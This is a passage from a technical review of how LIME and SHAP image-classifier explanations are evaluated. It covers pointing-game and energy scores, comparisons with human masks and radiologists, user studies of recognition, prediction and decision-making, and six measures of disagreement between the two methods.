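These two scores can differ sharply for the same map. Suppose the box is the object's 20 cells, the 12 marked cells on the object each have an attribution of 3, and the 18 marked cells off it each have 1. The highest cell is on the object, so the pointing game records a hit, and the energy score is 36/54 = 0.67. If the 70 unmarked cells each have a faint attribution of 0.5 instead of 0, the pointing game still records a hit, but the energy score falls to 40/89 = 0.45. A reader who looks only for the brightest spot might not notice any difference.

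LIME and Kernel SHAP score whole regions, so many pixels in their maps usually tie for the highest value. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, pick one of the tied pixels at random. If any tied pixel on the object counted as a hit, a map with the same value everywhere would get a perfect score. They also drop the original pointing game's tolerance, which counted a miss of up to 15 pixels as a hit. With both changes, the expected score for an image is the fraction of the top region that lies on the object.

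Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, which makes high scores easier to reach. Danese and colleagues tested a plain central blob that uses no information from the classifier. On 247 ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.69 in the pointing game and 0.50 on energy.

On 61 of those photographs, LIME scored 0.77 in the pointing game for a ResNet-50 and 0.80 for VGG16, another convolutional network, with energy scores of 0.63 and 0.61. Kernel SHAP scored 0.80 and 0.81 in the pointing game on two vision transformers, with energy scores of 0.67 and 0.68. These scores are less impressive when compared with the centre blob's. For LIME on the ResNet-50, the pointing score was less than a tenth above the blob's, and with so few photographs the difference could be due to chance.

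### LIME against ten people's drawings

Mohseni and Ragan used their 100 ImageNet photographs to test LIME on Google's Inception v3 network. LIME's precision was 0.39 and its recall was 0.58, almost the same as in the example with 100 cells. If both figures come from the same pixel totals, the IoU was about 0.30, and LIME highlighted about one and a half times the area that people marked. More than half of the area LIME highlighted was outside the masks. In their example of a cat, two of the highlighted patches did not touch the cat.

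Mohseni and Ragan read the low precision as a sign that LIME highlights irrelevant regions. That may be so, but the result also depends on their settings. They don't report how many regions LIME was allowed to highlight, and a smaller number would probably have raised precision and lowered recall. They also don't explain how they turned a graded mask into the yes-or-no mask needed to calculate precision. Requiring agreement from five people instead of one would shrink the mask, which would tend to lower precision and raise recall.

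The study gives no score for a centre blob or for random regions either. It shows that this version of LIME often highlighted more than people would, but it doesn't show whether another method would have matched people more closely.

### When people rate the same maps

Mohseni and colleagues' 2021 study compared mask scores with people's opinions of the maps. It used Grad-CAM to explain a VGG-19 network's classifications of 100 PASCAL VOC photographs of cats and dogs, and scored each map against both the graded mask and the plain outline. The two scores had a correlation of 0.90, so for photographs of cats and dogs, scoring against an outline gives similar results to scoring against a mask from ten annotators.

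They then had 200 people on Mechanical Turk rate how well "the AI" was explaining the object, from 1 to 10. Each person rated 14 maps, and the researchers discarded the first four ratings as practice. The ratings correlated more strongly with the scores from the graded mask (0.43) than with those from the outline (0.27).

So a mask that records importance predicts people's opinions better than an outline does, but neither predicts them well. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. (The 0.27 may be a slip. The paper gives the same number as the intercept of the fitted line, while the slope is 0.31, and in the paper's other two comparisons of this kind the slope equals the correlation. The graded mask would still come out ahead.)

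Some of the mismatch arose because people rated the maps leniently. Nobody rated any map below 3, even though several had mask scores below 0.3. The low-scoring maps came from photographs with more than one cat or dog, where Grad-CAM had highlighted only one of the animals and so missed half of the mask. A person could reasonably think that one dog is enough to justify the label "dog", although Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have paid much attention.

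A second group of people rated LIME maps for the same photographs and network, and gave them lower ratings than the first group gave Grad-CAM maps. The difference did not match the mask scores. On the fitted lines, an error of 0.5 corresponds to a rating of about 0.68 for LIME and 0.74 for Grad-CAM, if the ratings run from 0 to 1. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that people disliked LIME's blocky superpixels and preferred Grad-CAM's smooth colouring.

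This would be a bias towards appearance, but the evidence for it is indirect. Two maps with the same total error can have errors in different places, and different people rated the two methods. The simplest check would have been to smooth the LIME maps and collect ratings again. The study also doesn't report an average mask error for either method, so we can't tell whether LIME or Grad-CAM came closer to the regions that people marked.

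Mohseni and colleagues also concluded that people mind missing parts of the object more than highlighted background. If so, people might tolerate the LIME maps of 2018, whose main fault was highlighting too much. But the conclusion rests on comparing two slopes, −0.31 for maps that missed much of the object and −0.12 for maps that highlighted much of the background. A slope also depends on how much the error varies from map to map, and an error averaged over a large background may vary little. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the mild ratings for maps that missed an entire dog.

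### The same method on different networks

An explanation's score against a human mask depends on both the explanation method and the network. Keeping the method fixed while changing the network shows how much the network contributes. Zhang, Singh, Gadiraju and Anand did this with SHAP in a 2019 study, *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*. According to Morrison, Mehra and Perer in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, the study collected the regions that people considered important for an image's class and compared them with SHAP maps of three convolutional networks, Inception, ResNet and VGG. Mohseni and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that some networks learn features closer to human intuition than others.

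If a SHAP map of one network matches the regions people mark better than a SHAP map of another, the difference comes from the networks, not from SHAP. The networks may use different parts of the photograph. They may also respond differently to the value that replaces hidden pixels, as the ResNet and the vision transformer did in Jain and colleagues' tests with black patches.

In 2023, Morrison and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, which uses a network's gradients to score regions, on different networks. They used the 100 ImageNet photographs and human masks from the benchmark. Neither method is LIME or SHAP, but the test shows whether a ranking of methods depends on the network. The table gives the average IoU with the human masks.

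| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Swin | Attention-based | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| CaiT | Attention-based | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Grad-CAM scored higher than XRAI on average, with 0.19 against 0.15, but XRAI scored higher on EfficientNet. The ranking of the networks also depends on the method, with Swin looking most human under Grad-CAM and least human under XRAI. The pattern held for photographs on which all four networks predicted the same class, so different predictions don't explain it.

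A study that tests LIME or SHAP on a single network, such as the 2018 test on Inception v3, can't separate these influences. Comparing LIME's IoU of about 0.30 in that test with the numbers in the table also doesn't show that LIME is better, because the studies used different networks and may have drawn the edge of the highlighted area differently.

### Mammograms and two radiologists

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (2022), Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan trained a small convolutional network, originally designed for brain scans, to label mammograms as benign or malignant, a task where the right region matters a great deal. The network was right on 54 of 56 test images. They explained all 56 predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE, the method from Petsiuk and colleagues. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, giving more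 weight to masks that keep the class score high. It doesn't use superpixels.

To compare the methods with each other, Rafferty and colleagues counted the pixels in LIME's six most important regions and took the same number of top pixels from the SHAP and RISE maps. On average, LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. Only 9% were common to all three. The pairwise shares correspond to IoUs of 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13.

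Even these low numbers may overstate the methods' agreement with people, because some of it, perhaps most of it, could be due to chance. If LIME's six regions cover a fifth of the image, two random selections of that size would share a fifth of their pixels on average. The paper doesn't report how much of the image the regions covered.

Rafferty and colleagues applied three statistics to the comparison:

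- *One-way analysis of variance* checks whether groups have different averages. It found a significant difference only between the LIME–RISE agreement and the RISE–SHAP agreement (p = 0.003). This means that one pair agrees more than another, and says nothing about whether either agrees well.
- *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for unrelated orders. Over all pixels, LIME and SHAP averaged 0.15, while the other two pairs were at or below 0.004.
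- *Rank-biased overlap* also compares rankings but gives more weight to the top. It runs from 0 to 1, and the averages for LIME and SHAP were between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on how strongly the top counted. The other pairs were closer still to 0.

LIME and RISE therefore shared the most pixels, while LIME and SHAP had the most similar rankings. Rafferty and colleagues attribute the similar rankings to superpixels, which both methods use, but the similarity may instead come from how the software ordered tied pixels. Their LIME code gave each pixel a one if it was inside the top six regions and a zero otherwise, so all of LIME's top pixels were tied. If the software listed ties by their position in the image for both LIME and SHAP, the two rankings would look similar for that reason alone.

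For the comparison with medical judgement, two radiologists received ten of the images with all three explanations. They scored each explanation from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement), but didn't draw masks.

| Total score out of 30 | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Second radiologist | 4 | 4 | 7 |

No explanation got a 3, and half of the 60 scores were 0. The radiologists said that the maps highlighted fragments of tumours along with many irrelevant areas, but never a whole tumour. They also complained that the explanations included nothing about the shape or margin of a mass, or the density of the tissue. A heat map can't provide this information, since even a perfect outline of the tumour wouldn't show whether the network had responded to a ragged margin.

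Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, probably because it doesn't use superpixels and can pick out small areas. But RISE scored highest only with the first radiologist. The second gave SHAP the highest total, and gave RISE and LIME equal totals. The two radiologists gave the same score to 17 of the 30 explanations, and they agreed least about RISE, where only 4 of 10 scores matched. Ten images and two readers are too few to rank three methods, but they are enough to show that none of these maps was close to what a radiologist would mark.

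On mammograms with an irregular breast shape, all three methods sometimes highlighted the black background outside the breast. Rafferty and colleagues blame the methods because the network was so accurate. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, but it is a weak one, since a network can classify 56 images well by using something other than the tumour. The network, or how it reacts to hidden regions, might equally explain why three different methods go wrong on the same images.

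The settings may also have contributed. The researchers tuned LIME's superpixels to be small but left SHAP's segmentation at its default, so the two methods scored different regions.

### Whether LIME or SHAP wins depends on the score

Danese and colleagues introduce WaFR, which explains predictions on very large images by repeatedly splitting the regions that affect the prediction. They compared it with 12 other methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, and reported both the pointing game and the energy score, so readers can check whether the relative ranking of LIME and Kernel SHAP depends on the score.

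These tests compare explanations with defects, tumours and objects that someone had annotated. Nobody was asked which regions seemed important, so the scores measure plausibility only if people would point to the annotated regions. That assumption seems safe enough for a scratched circuit board. Danese and colleagues themselves warn that the annotated region may not contain all the evidence a classifier uses.

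For most of these images, the paper reports the pointing game as the distance between each method and WaFR, so smaller numbers are better in the last two columns below. Larger numbers are better in the other columns. VisA and Real-IAD are collections of images of industrial products with defects. The tissue images are sections of lymph-node slides with tumours. The aerial test used only 20 photographs, and the model being explained was an object detector instead of a classifier.

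| Images | Energy, LIME | Energy, Kernel SHAP | Energy of top 0.1% of pixels, LIME | Energy of top 0.1% of pixels, Kernel SHAP | Pointing, LIME's distance behind WaFR | Pointing, Kernel SHAP's distance behind WaFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Real-IAD | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Tissue | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
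| Aerial | 0.01 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Kernel SHAP comes first on all four collections by the energy score, but LIME is clearly ahead in the pointing game on three of them: both sets of industrial products and the aerial photographs. On the aerial photographs, LIME hit an object in 47% of cases and Kernel SHAP in 2%. On the tissue images, the two methods are about level in the pointing game.

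Kernel SHAP's lead over LIME in energy on VisA depends on how the results are averaged. The averages in the table give equal weight to each image size, including sizes with few images. If each image at each size counts equally instead, the lead nearly disappears, with LIME 0.577 behind WaFR and Kernel SHAP 0.574 behind. These two distances also come from slightly different sets of images, because each covers only the images that both the method and WaFR completed. On Real-IAD, Kernel SHAP's lead remains when images are weighted equally.

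The columns for the top 0.1% of pixels explain most of the reversal. In these columns, Danese and colleagues set the rest of the map to zero before calculating the energy score. LIME's score on Real-IAD then rose from 0.09 to 0.59 and overtook Kernel SHAP's. LIME's strongest attributions were often in the right place, but its maps also spread a lot of weak positive attribution over the rest of the image, like the 0.5 in the example with 100 cells. RISE is the extreme case, with its score rising from 0.03 to 0.77 on the same images.

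LIME's maps of these products would therefore be more useful to someone who wants to find a defect quickly, as long as the software shows only the strongest spots. The full maps would be mostly noise. Whoever sets the colour scale of a heat map chooses how much of it to show, perhaps without realising that this can determine which method looks more sensible.

The reversal may not come from the different regressions in LIME and Kernel SHAP, because the scores don't fit the segmentation described in the paper. According to the paper, both methods used the same segmentation, 50 superpixels made with SLIC. In one test with artificial scenes of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, each of 50 regions would contain about 1.3 million pixels, while the target had at most 65,536. Even if a method always ranked the right region first, a random pixel from that region would land on the target at most about one time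 in twenty. Kernel SHAP scored close to 0, which is possible with such regions, but LIME scored 0.49, which is far too high for them.

The energy scores support the same conclusion. Kernel SHAP's score on VisA is 0.159 whether one keeps the top 0.1% or the top 1% of pixels, which is expected if its top region covers more than 1% of the image. LIME's score falls from 0.41 to 0.26 over the same range, so its strongest areas must often have been smaller than 1% of the image. LIME probably ran with much finer regions than Kernel SHAP did, or some later step added detail to its maps. The strongest spot can fit inside a small defect only if the regions are small, whatever weights the regression uses.

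## What people make of the explanations they are shown

Some experiments show people explanations and record how they respond, whereas the people who draw human reference masks never see an explanation. Participants may rate an explanation, recognise an object from the highlighted part of the image, predict what the classifier will do, or use the explanation to make a decision. An explanation can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

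For the classifier that responds to sofas and calls them cats, a faithful map would colour the sofa, but most people would give a higher rating to a map that colours the cat's face. If they saw only the highlighted part of the image, they would also recognise the cat from its face but not from the sofa. Ratings and recognition therefore both favour the false explanation, because they measure plausibility.

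Asking people to predict a classifier's output can favour a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one. If a classifier identifies cats by the sofas they sit on, someone who has studied several maps highlighting the sofa might guess that it will call a dog on a sofa a cat, while someone who has studied maps highlighting the cat's face would expect "dog". But people may guess wrong because the maps are unfaithful or because they are hard to read.

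The decisions people make with the help of explanations matter most in practice, but people rarely rely on the explanation alone. Someone judging whether the label "cat" is right can look at the photograph. To show that an explanation helped, researchers need to know how well people decide without it. Even an improvement wouldn't prove that the explanation was faithful to the classifier, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of nonsense explanations shows.

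### Rating an explanation

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) asked people to rate LIME against GLIME, their variant of it. GLIME builds LIME's distance weighting into the sampling, so it draws mostly samples close to the original image and weights them equally. One version still hides superpixels and, with enough samples, approaches LIME's attributions. Another adds random noise to the image instead, so it doesn't need a value to replace hidden pixels.

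The version of LIME in this comparison may have been worse than the one most people use. Tan and colleagues measure distance by the number of hidden regions, so at a kernel width of 0.25, hiding one region reduces a sample's weight to about one ten-millionth. The cosine distance in LIME's released software reduces the weights far less. With their distance measure, LIME's surrogate model explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output, and its top 20 superpixels changed considerably between random seeds. GLIME's superpixel version was stable, but at that width it would hardly ever hide a region, so nearly all its samples would be the unaltered photograph.

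Ten people took part in each half of the rating test. In the first half, people saw photographs the network had classified correctly and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation matched their intuitive understanding. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. In the second half, people saw photographs the network had misclassified and rated how much each explanation helped them see why it was wrong. LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42.

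GLIME scored higher on seven of the ten photographs in the first half and on all ten in the second. If two methods were equally good, one would win on at least seven of ten photographs about a third of the time, so the first result is weak evidence. One would win on all ten only about once in 500 tries. Tan and colleagues call both differences significant, but they report no statistical test in the main text and no measure there of how much the ratings varied.

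LIME's rating of 2.96, almost exactly the middle of the scale, is as direct a measure as any of whether its maps match intuition. But only ten people took part, and the maps they saw may have been unusually poor for LIME. They also didn't know how the network worked, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers who divided the credit for Lundberg and Lee's sickness score knew how that score was calculated. The ratings for wrong predictions have a further weakness, because people reported feeling helped but nobody checked whether they had found the real cause of the mistake.

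### Recognising the object

The user study in *MorphoSHAP*, from September 2026, combined a recognition task with a choice between heat maps. MorphoSHAP computes Shapley values for connected light and dark shapes, which can be nested, instead of for superpixels. The study compared it with Grad-CAM, ShapBPT and the rectangles of SHAP's Partition Explainer on 150 ImageNet photographs. It had 43 participants, or 42 according to the appendix, and each was supposed to see 20 photographs. That would give at most 860 trials, but the paper reports 976.

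Participants first saw one heat map and a copy of the photograph with only the highlighted part visible. They chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". For every method, the visible part had the same area as MorphoSHAP's most important shape. People recognised the object in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with the rectangles.

An analysis of variance found that recognition differed between methods (p < 0.01), and the paper concludes that MorphoSHAP significantly improved it. But this test shows only that the four methods were not all equal, and Grad-CAM had the highest score. With about 244 trials per method, chance could easily explain the two-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP, and perhaps the four-point gap between MorphoSHAP and ShapBPT. The eight-point gap between MorphoSHAP and the rectangles is harder to attribute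 to chance.

The paper calls this task "forward simulation", which normally means predicting a model's output, but the correct answer here was the object in the photograph, whatever the classifier had used to identify it. An explanation that showed a clean cut-out of a cat would therefore get a perfect score even if the classifier had identified the cat from a sofa.

Participants then saw the whole photograph, its label and all four heat maps, and chose the one or two that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". MorphoSHAP got 60.1%, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM only 15.2%, despite having the highest recognition score. These shares add up to almost 100%, which leaves nothing for the rectangles, the fourth option. The instructions were to prefer maps that picked out the relevant pixels without being too broad. Participants couldn't know which pixels were relevant to the classifier,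 so they probably looked for a map that fitted the object closely.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether heat maps help people judge how good a classifier is. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology because such people might later evaluate classifiers professionally. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods: LIME, Grad-CAM, or Guided Backpropagation, which uses a network's gradients to produce maps that resemble drawings of an object's edges.

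The classifier was a ResNet50. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network would get right. They also predicted whether it would classify each of six other photographs correctly. The analysis covers 166 people. The table gives each group's average and, in brackets, the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the Grad-CAM group.

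| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the accuracy estimate, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 (0.2 to 4.2 more) | 21.3 (1.3 to 5.1 more) |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% (1 fewer to 5 more) | 40% (1 to 6 more) |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 (0.30 less to 0.17 more) | 3.87 (0.33 less to 0.11 more) |

People did somewhat worse with LIME than with Grad-CAM on both tasks, and the intervals make it unlikely that this was chance. Their performance did not differ clearly between LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Kares and colleagues had registered the prediction that Guided Backpropagation would do best, so the result doesn't simply reflect their expectations.

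The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped, and they may not have. Networks of this kind classify about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six photographs for each class were drawn at random, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, while the participants were wrong 37% to 40% of the time.

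Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on classes whose maps had better automatic scores. With LIME, people's estimates were more accurate for classes with better deletion scores but less accurate for classes with better insertion scores. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were better for classes whose maps had more of their attribution inside the box around the object, while LIME showed no clear relation. These results all come from the same 12 classes, and the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between classes, which probably makes the relations look more certain than they are.

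Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and taught them to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. The first five usually came with heat maps, though some participants saw none. The new photographs came without maps, so people had to apply what they had learned. Another group studied maps of whatever catches the eye in a photograph, computed without the classifier, as a check on whether any map at all makes people pay more attention.

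The experiment used three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves by the background, one sorted leaves that most people can't tell apart, and one classified ImageNet photographs, half of them wrongly. Colin and colleagues tested six explanation methods, but not LIME or SHAP. The method most similar to them was Occlusion, which covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how the score changes. The table also includes SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. The figures are averages over the three sessions, and guessing would give 50%.

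| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Computed without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Each figure comes from about 30 people who made 21 predictions each, so two groups could differ by about 5 points by chance, or somewhat more because some people are better at the task than others. The three methods in the table gave a much larger improvement than that for huskies and wolves, and their improvement for leaves is probably real too. None of the six methods gave a noticeable improvement on the ImageNet photographs, and the small losses may be due to chance.

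The difference between the tasks makes sense if heat maps mainly show people which part of an image the classifier used. That was all people needed to know about the husky classifier, because its maps highlighted the background instead of the animal. When a network misclassifies an ordinary photograph, the map may still highlight the main object, in which case people learn nothing about why the answer was wrong.

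In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran a comparable experiment, testing LIME and four other kinds of explanation on tabular data and text. LIME clearly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output for tabular data, but showed no clear benefit for text. Colin and colleagues criticise the design because people always saw the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

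LIME explanations may also be easier to learn from when the data is a table rather than images. If an explanation shows that a high age raised one person's predicted risk, a reader can apply that to the next record, which also has an age column. But a superpixel on a cat's ear has no counterpart in the next photograph. *MorphoSHAP* makes the same point about superpixels, and it names its shapes by size and geometry partly so that people can compare explanations of different photographs.

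### Deciding with an explanation and without one

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Support System in Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera that films the digestive tract. Participants had to decide whether each image showed bleeding. They had no medical training, and most had a background in science or technology.

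The third method, CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility), varies one part of the input and records the highest and lowest resulting outputs, without fitting a surrogate model. If varying a region moves the score for "bleeding" between 0.3 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, the region's importance is 0.6. If the actual score is 0.8, the region's utility is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.83, so its current content is favourable to the label. Främling, who co-wrote the paper, developed CIU.

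Twenty people worked with each method. They judged 16 images first without explanations and then with them. Afterwards they marked explanations of 12 other images as correct or incorrect. Five of these explanations were deliberately wrong.

| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Images judged correctly with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
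| p-value for the difference | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Explanations judged correctly, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes for the whole study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

None of the three methods had a statistically significant effect on people's decisions. The abstract makes the stronger claim that CIU supported decisions better than LIME or SHAP. When shown explanations, the CIU group got more images right than the SHAP group, but the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-tailed p-value was 0.073.

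The design also makes the small gains for LIME and CIU hard to interpret. The round without explanations always came first, so people may have improved because they were seeing the images again. They already got about 14 of 16 right without help, which left little room for improvement. Knapič and colleagues also compared the two rounds as if different people had taken them. Comparing each person's two scores might have detected smaller effects.

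CIU's clearest advantage was in judging the 12 explanations, where its group scored higher than LIME's (p = 0.018). People with LIME and SHAP scored only a little above 7, the score someone would get by marking every explanation as correct. An explanation apparently counted as correct if it marked the right part of the image, which the researchers checked against masks and with a physician. The task therefore measured whether people could see that a map was in the wrong place. If a network used something other than the bleeding, a faithful map could count as incorrect.

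Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran a larger experiment with separate groups in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its maps seemed too noisy to be useful, and they didn't test LIME. The closest method they tested was extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area of a photograph that keeps the class score as high as possible.

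The 320 participants saw photographs with the label and confidence score that a ResNet-34 classifier had given each one, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map or three similar photographs from the training data. One kind of heat map came from a salient-object detector, a separate network that highlights the main object in any photograph without using the classifier. About half of the participants judged ordinary ImageNet classes and the rest judged dog breeds. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions, with the standard deviation between participants in brackets.

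| Shown besides the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 (8.3) | 61.7 (11.4) |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 (8.1) | 60.6 (9.3) |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 (6.9) | 56.7 (10.6) |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 (7.6) | 61.7 (10.9) |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 (5.9) | 57.2 (10.6) |

Each group had at least 30 people, so a difference between two ImageNet groups is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The heat maps made no detectable difference on ImageNet. People shown similar photographs did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the salient-object map. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar photographs both led to significantly worse decisions than the confidence score alone. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a heat map often covers a large part of the dog's body without showing which feature identifies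 the breed.

Heat maps look more useful in another calculation, which left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People with only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heat maps about 87% to 89%. People who saw explanations were generally more willing to accept a label, and since most labels in ImageNet are right, this may account for part of the gain. But it can't explain the gain from the salient-object map, because people who saw that map rejected more labels than the others did. That gain also can't come from understanding the classifier, since the map contained no information about it.

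Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, compared with 77% for the six who saw similar photographs. None of the researchers worked with the confidence score alone, so the test doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped them, but experience with heat maps evidently didn't make up for the maps' weaknesses.

They also compared people's decisions with how well each map matched the box around the object (its IoU), using 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection. The strongest correlation was 0.22, between Grad-CAM's IoU and people's accuracy on ImageNet. For extremal perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations were close to zero. A map that fits the object well may therefore do little to help someone check the label.

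Results for tabular data also vary. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which attributions helped people predict the risk of low blood oxygen from medical records, and another in which they hardly helped people predict house prices and sometimes made the predictions worse. In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, fraud analysts and other reviewers became more confident but not more accurate.

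### Does liking an explanation go with understanding?

In these experiments, how much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to how well they performed with it. Participants in Kares and colleagues' study were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of map, although Grad-CAM led to better predictions than LIME. They rated the explanations nearly 4 out of 5 but got almost four in ten predictions wrong. Hase and Bansal also found that ratings did not predict how helpful an explanation was.

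In Knapič and colleagues' study, the participants shown SHAP explanations were more satisfied than those shown LIME explanations (p = 0.01) but got slightly fewer images right. Satisfaction correlated with correct decisions at 0.48 in the SHAP group and −0.52 in the LIME group, so the more satisfied LIME participants tended to make fewer correct decisions. Knapič and colleagues suggest that people who were good at the task noticed how much better LIME's explanations could have been.

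That may be right, but 20 people are too few to measure a correlation well. The true correlation for LIME could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.8. The researchers also tested eight characteristics in each group, including age, gender and time spent, so one or two of the 24 correlations would probably look significant by chance.

Ratings can be useful for judging whether people will accept an explanation, but they are riskier as evidence that people have understood the classifier, because a pleasing map can make a wrong label more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on the adversarial dog photographs, people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the network's mistakes more often than people who saw only its confidence score.

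### The method or its display?

People respond to the picture they are shown, and the released versions of these methods draw it differently. In Knapič and colleagues' experiment, LIME and CIU outlined the important areas for one class in yellow, while SHAP coloured regions green and red for both "bleeding" and "not bleeding" at once. The SHAP group took about 50% longer to finish than the LIME group (p = 0.01). This was probably because the display was more complicated, since Shapley values do not require two classes or two colours.

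Kares and colleagues drew their maps in the usual way, so the photograph was clearly visible behind Grad-CAM's colours, faint behind LIME's regions and absent behind Guided Backpropagation's edges. They acknowledge that this may have made Grad-CAM easier to use, although they also placed the original photograph directly above every map. They suspect the effect was small, since people were equally satisfied with all three kinds of map. That argument isn't strong, because satisfaction also didn't reflect the difference in how well people predicted.

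Mohseni and colleagues had a similar problem when people rated LIME's blocky maps below Grad-CAM's smooth ones. The recognition task in *MorphoSHAP* controlled for the size of the visible area but not for its form. MorphoSHAP revealed one connected shape, while the other methods revealed their highest-scoring pixels, which could lie in several places.

Colin et al. and Nguyen et al. come closer to separating the two influences by testing maps computed without the classifier. These maps look like explanations but contain no information about the classifier's reasoning, so any benefit from them must come from the display or the attention it attracts. In the task with huskies and wolves, the six real methods beat such a map by 7 to 24 points, and the larger gaps are good evidence that people learned something about the classifier. On ImageNet, neither experiment found a clear advantage for the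 real maps.

Nobody ran this check for LIME or SHAP in the experiments described here. Tan and colleagues' comparison comes closest to holding the display constant, because LIME and GLIME can colour the same superpixels in the same way. Researchers could swap LIME's and SHAP's drawing styles, showing SHAP's values as yellow outlines and LIME's in green and red, and test whether people's preferences and predictions depend on the values or the drawing style.

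## Where LIME and SHAP disagree with each other

For the same prediction of the same classifier, LIME may rank a cat's face as the most important region while SHAP ranks its ear highest. This disagreement matters to someone who wants to know which part of the cat the classifier used, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it relied on the cat or the sofa.

### Six measures of disagreement

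For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. An invented example with five regions shows how the measures work. Regions are ranked by the size of their attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs, so a region with a strong negative attribution ranks high.

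| Region | LIME | Rank | SHAP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | +0.40 | 1 | +0.20 | 3 |
| Sofa | −0.20 | 2 | +0.25 | 2 |
| Ear | +0.15 | 3 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Flank | +0.10 | 4 | +0.10 | 4 |
| Window | +0.02 | 5 | −0.05 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only the top k regions, here the top three. The other two use all five.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Regions in both top threes | 3/3 = 1 |
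| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign (face, ear) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank (sofa) | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same sign and the same rank | 0/3 = 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of regions in the same order | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) | 1 − 48/120 = 0.60 |

In the last row, d is the difference between a region's two ranks, and n is the number of regions. Agreement between these two explanations is perfect by one measure and zero by another. The rank correlation also depends on how negative attributions are ranked. If they rank below positive ones, the sofa drops to the bottom of LIME's list and the correlation falls to 0.20.

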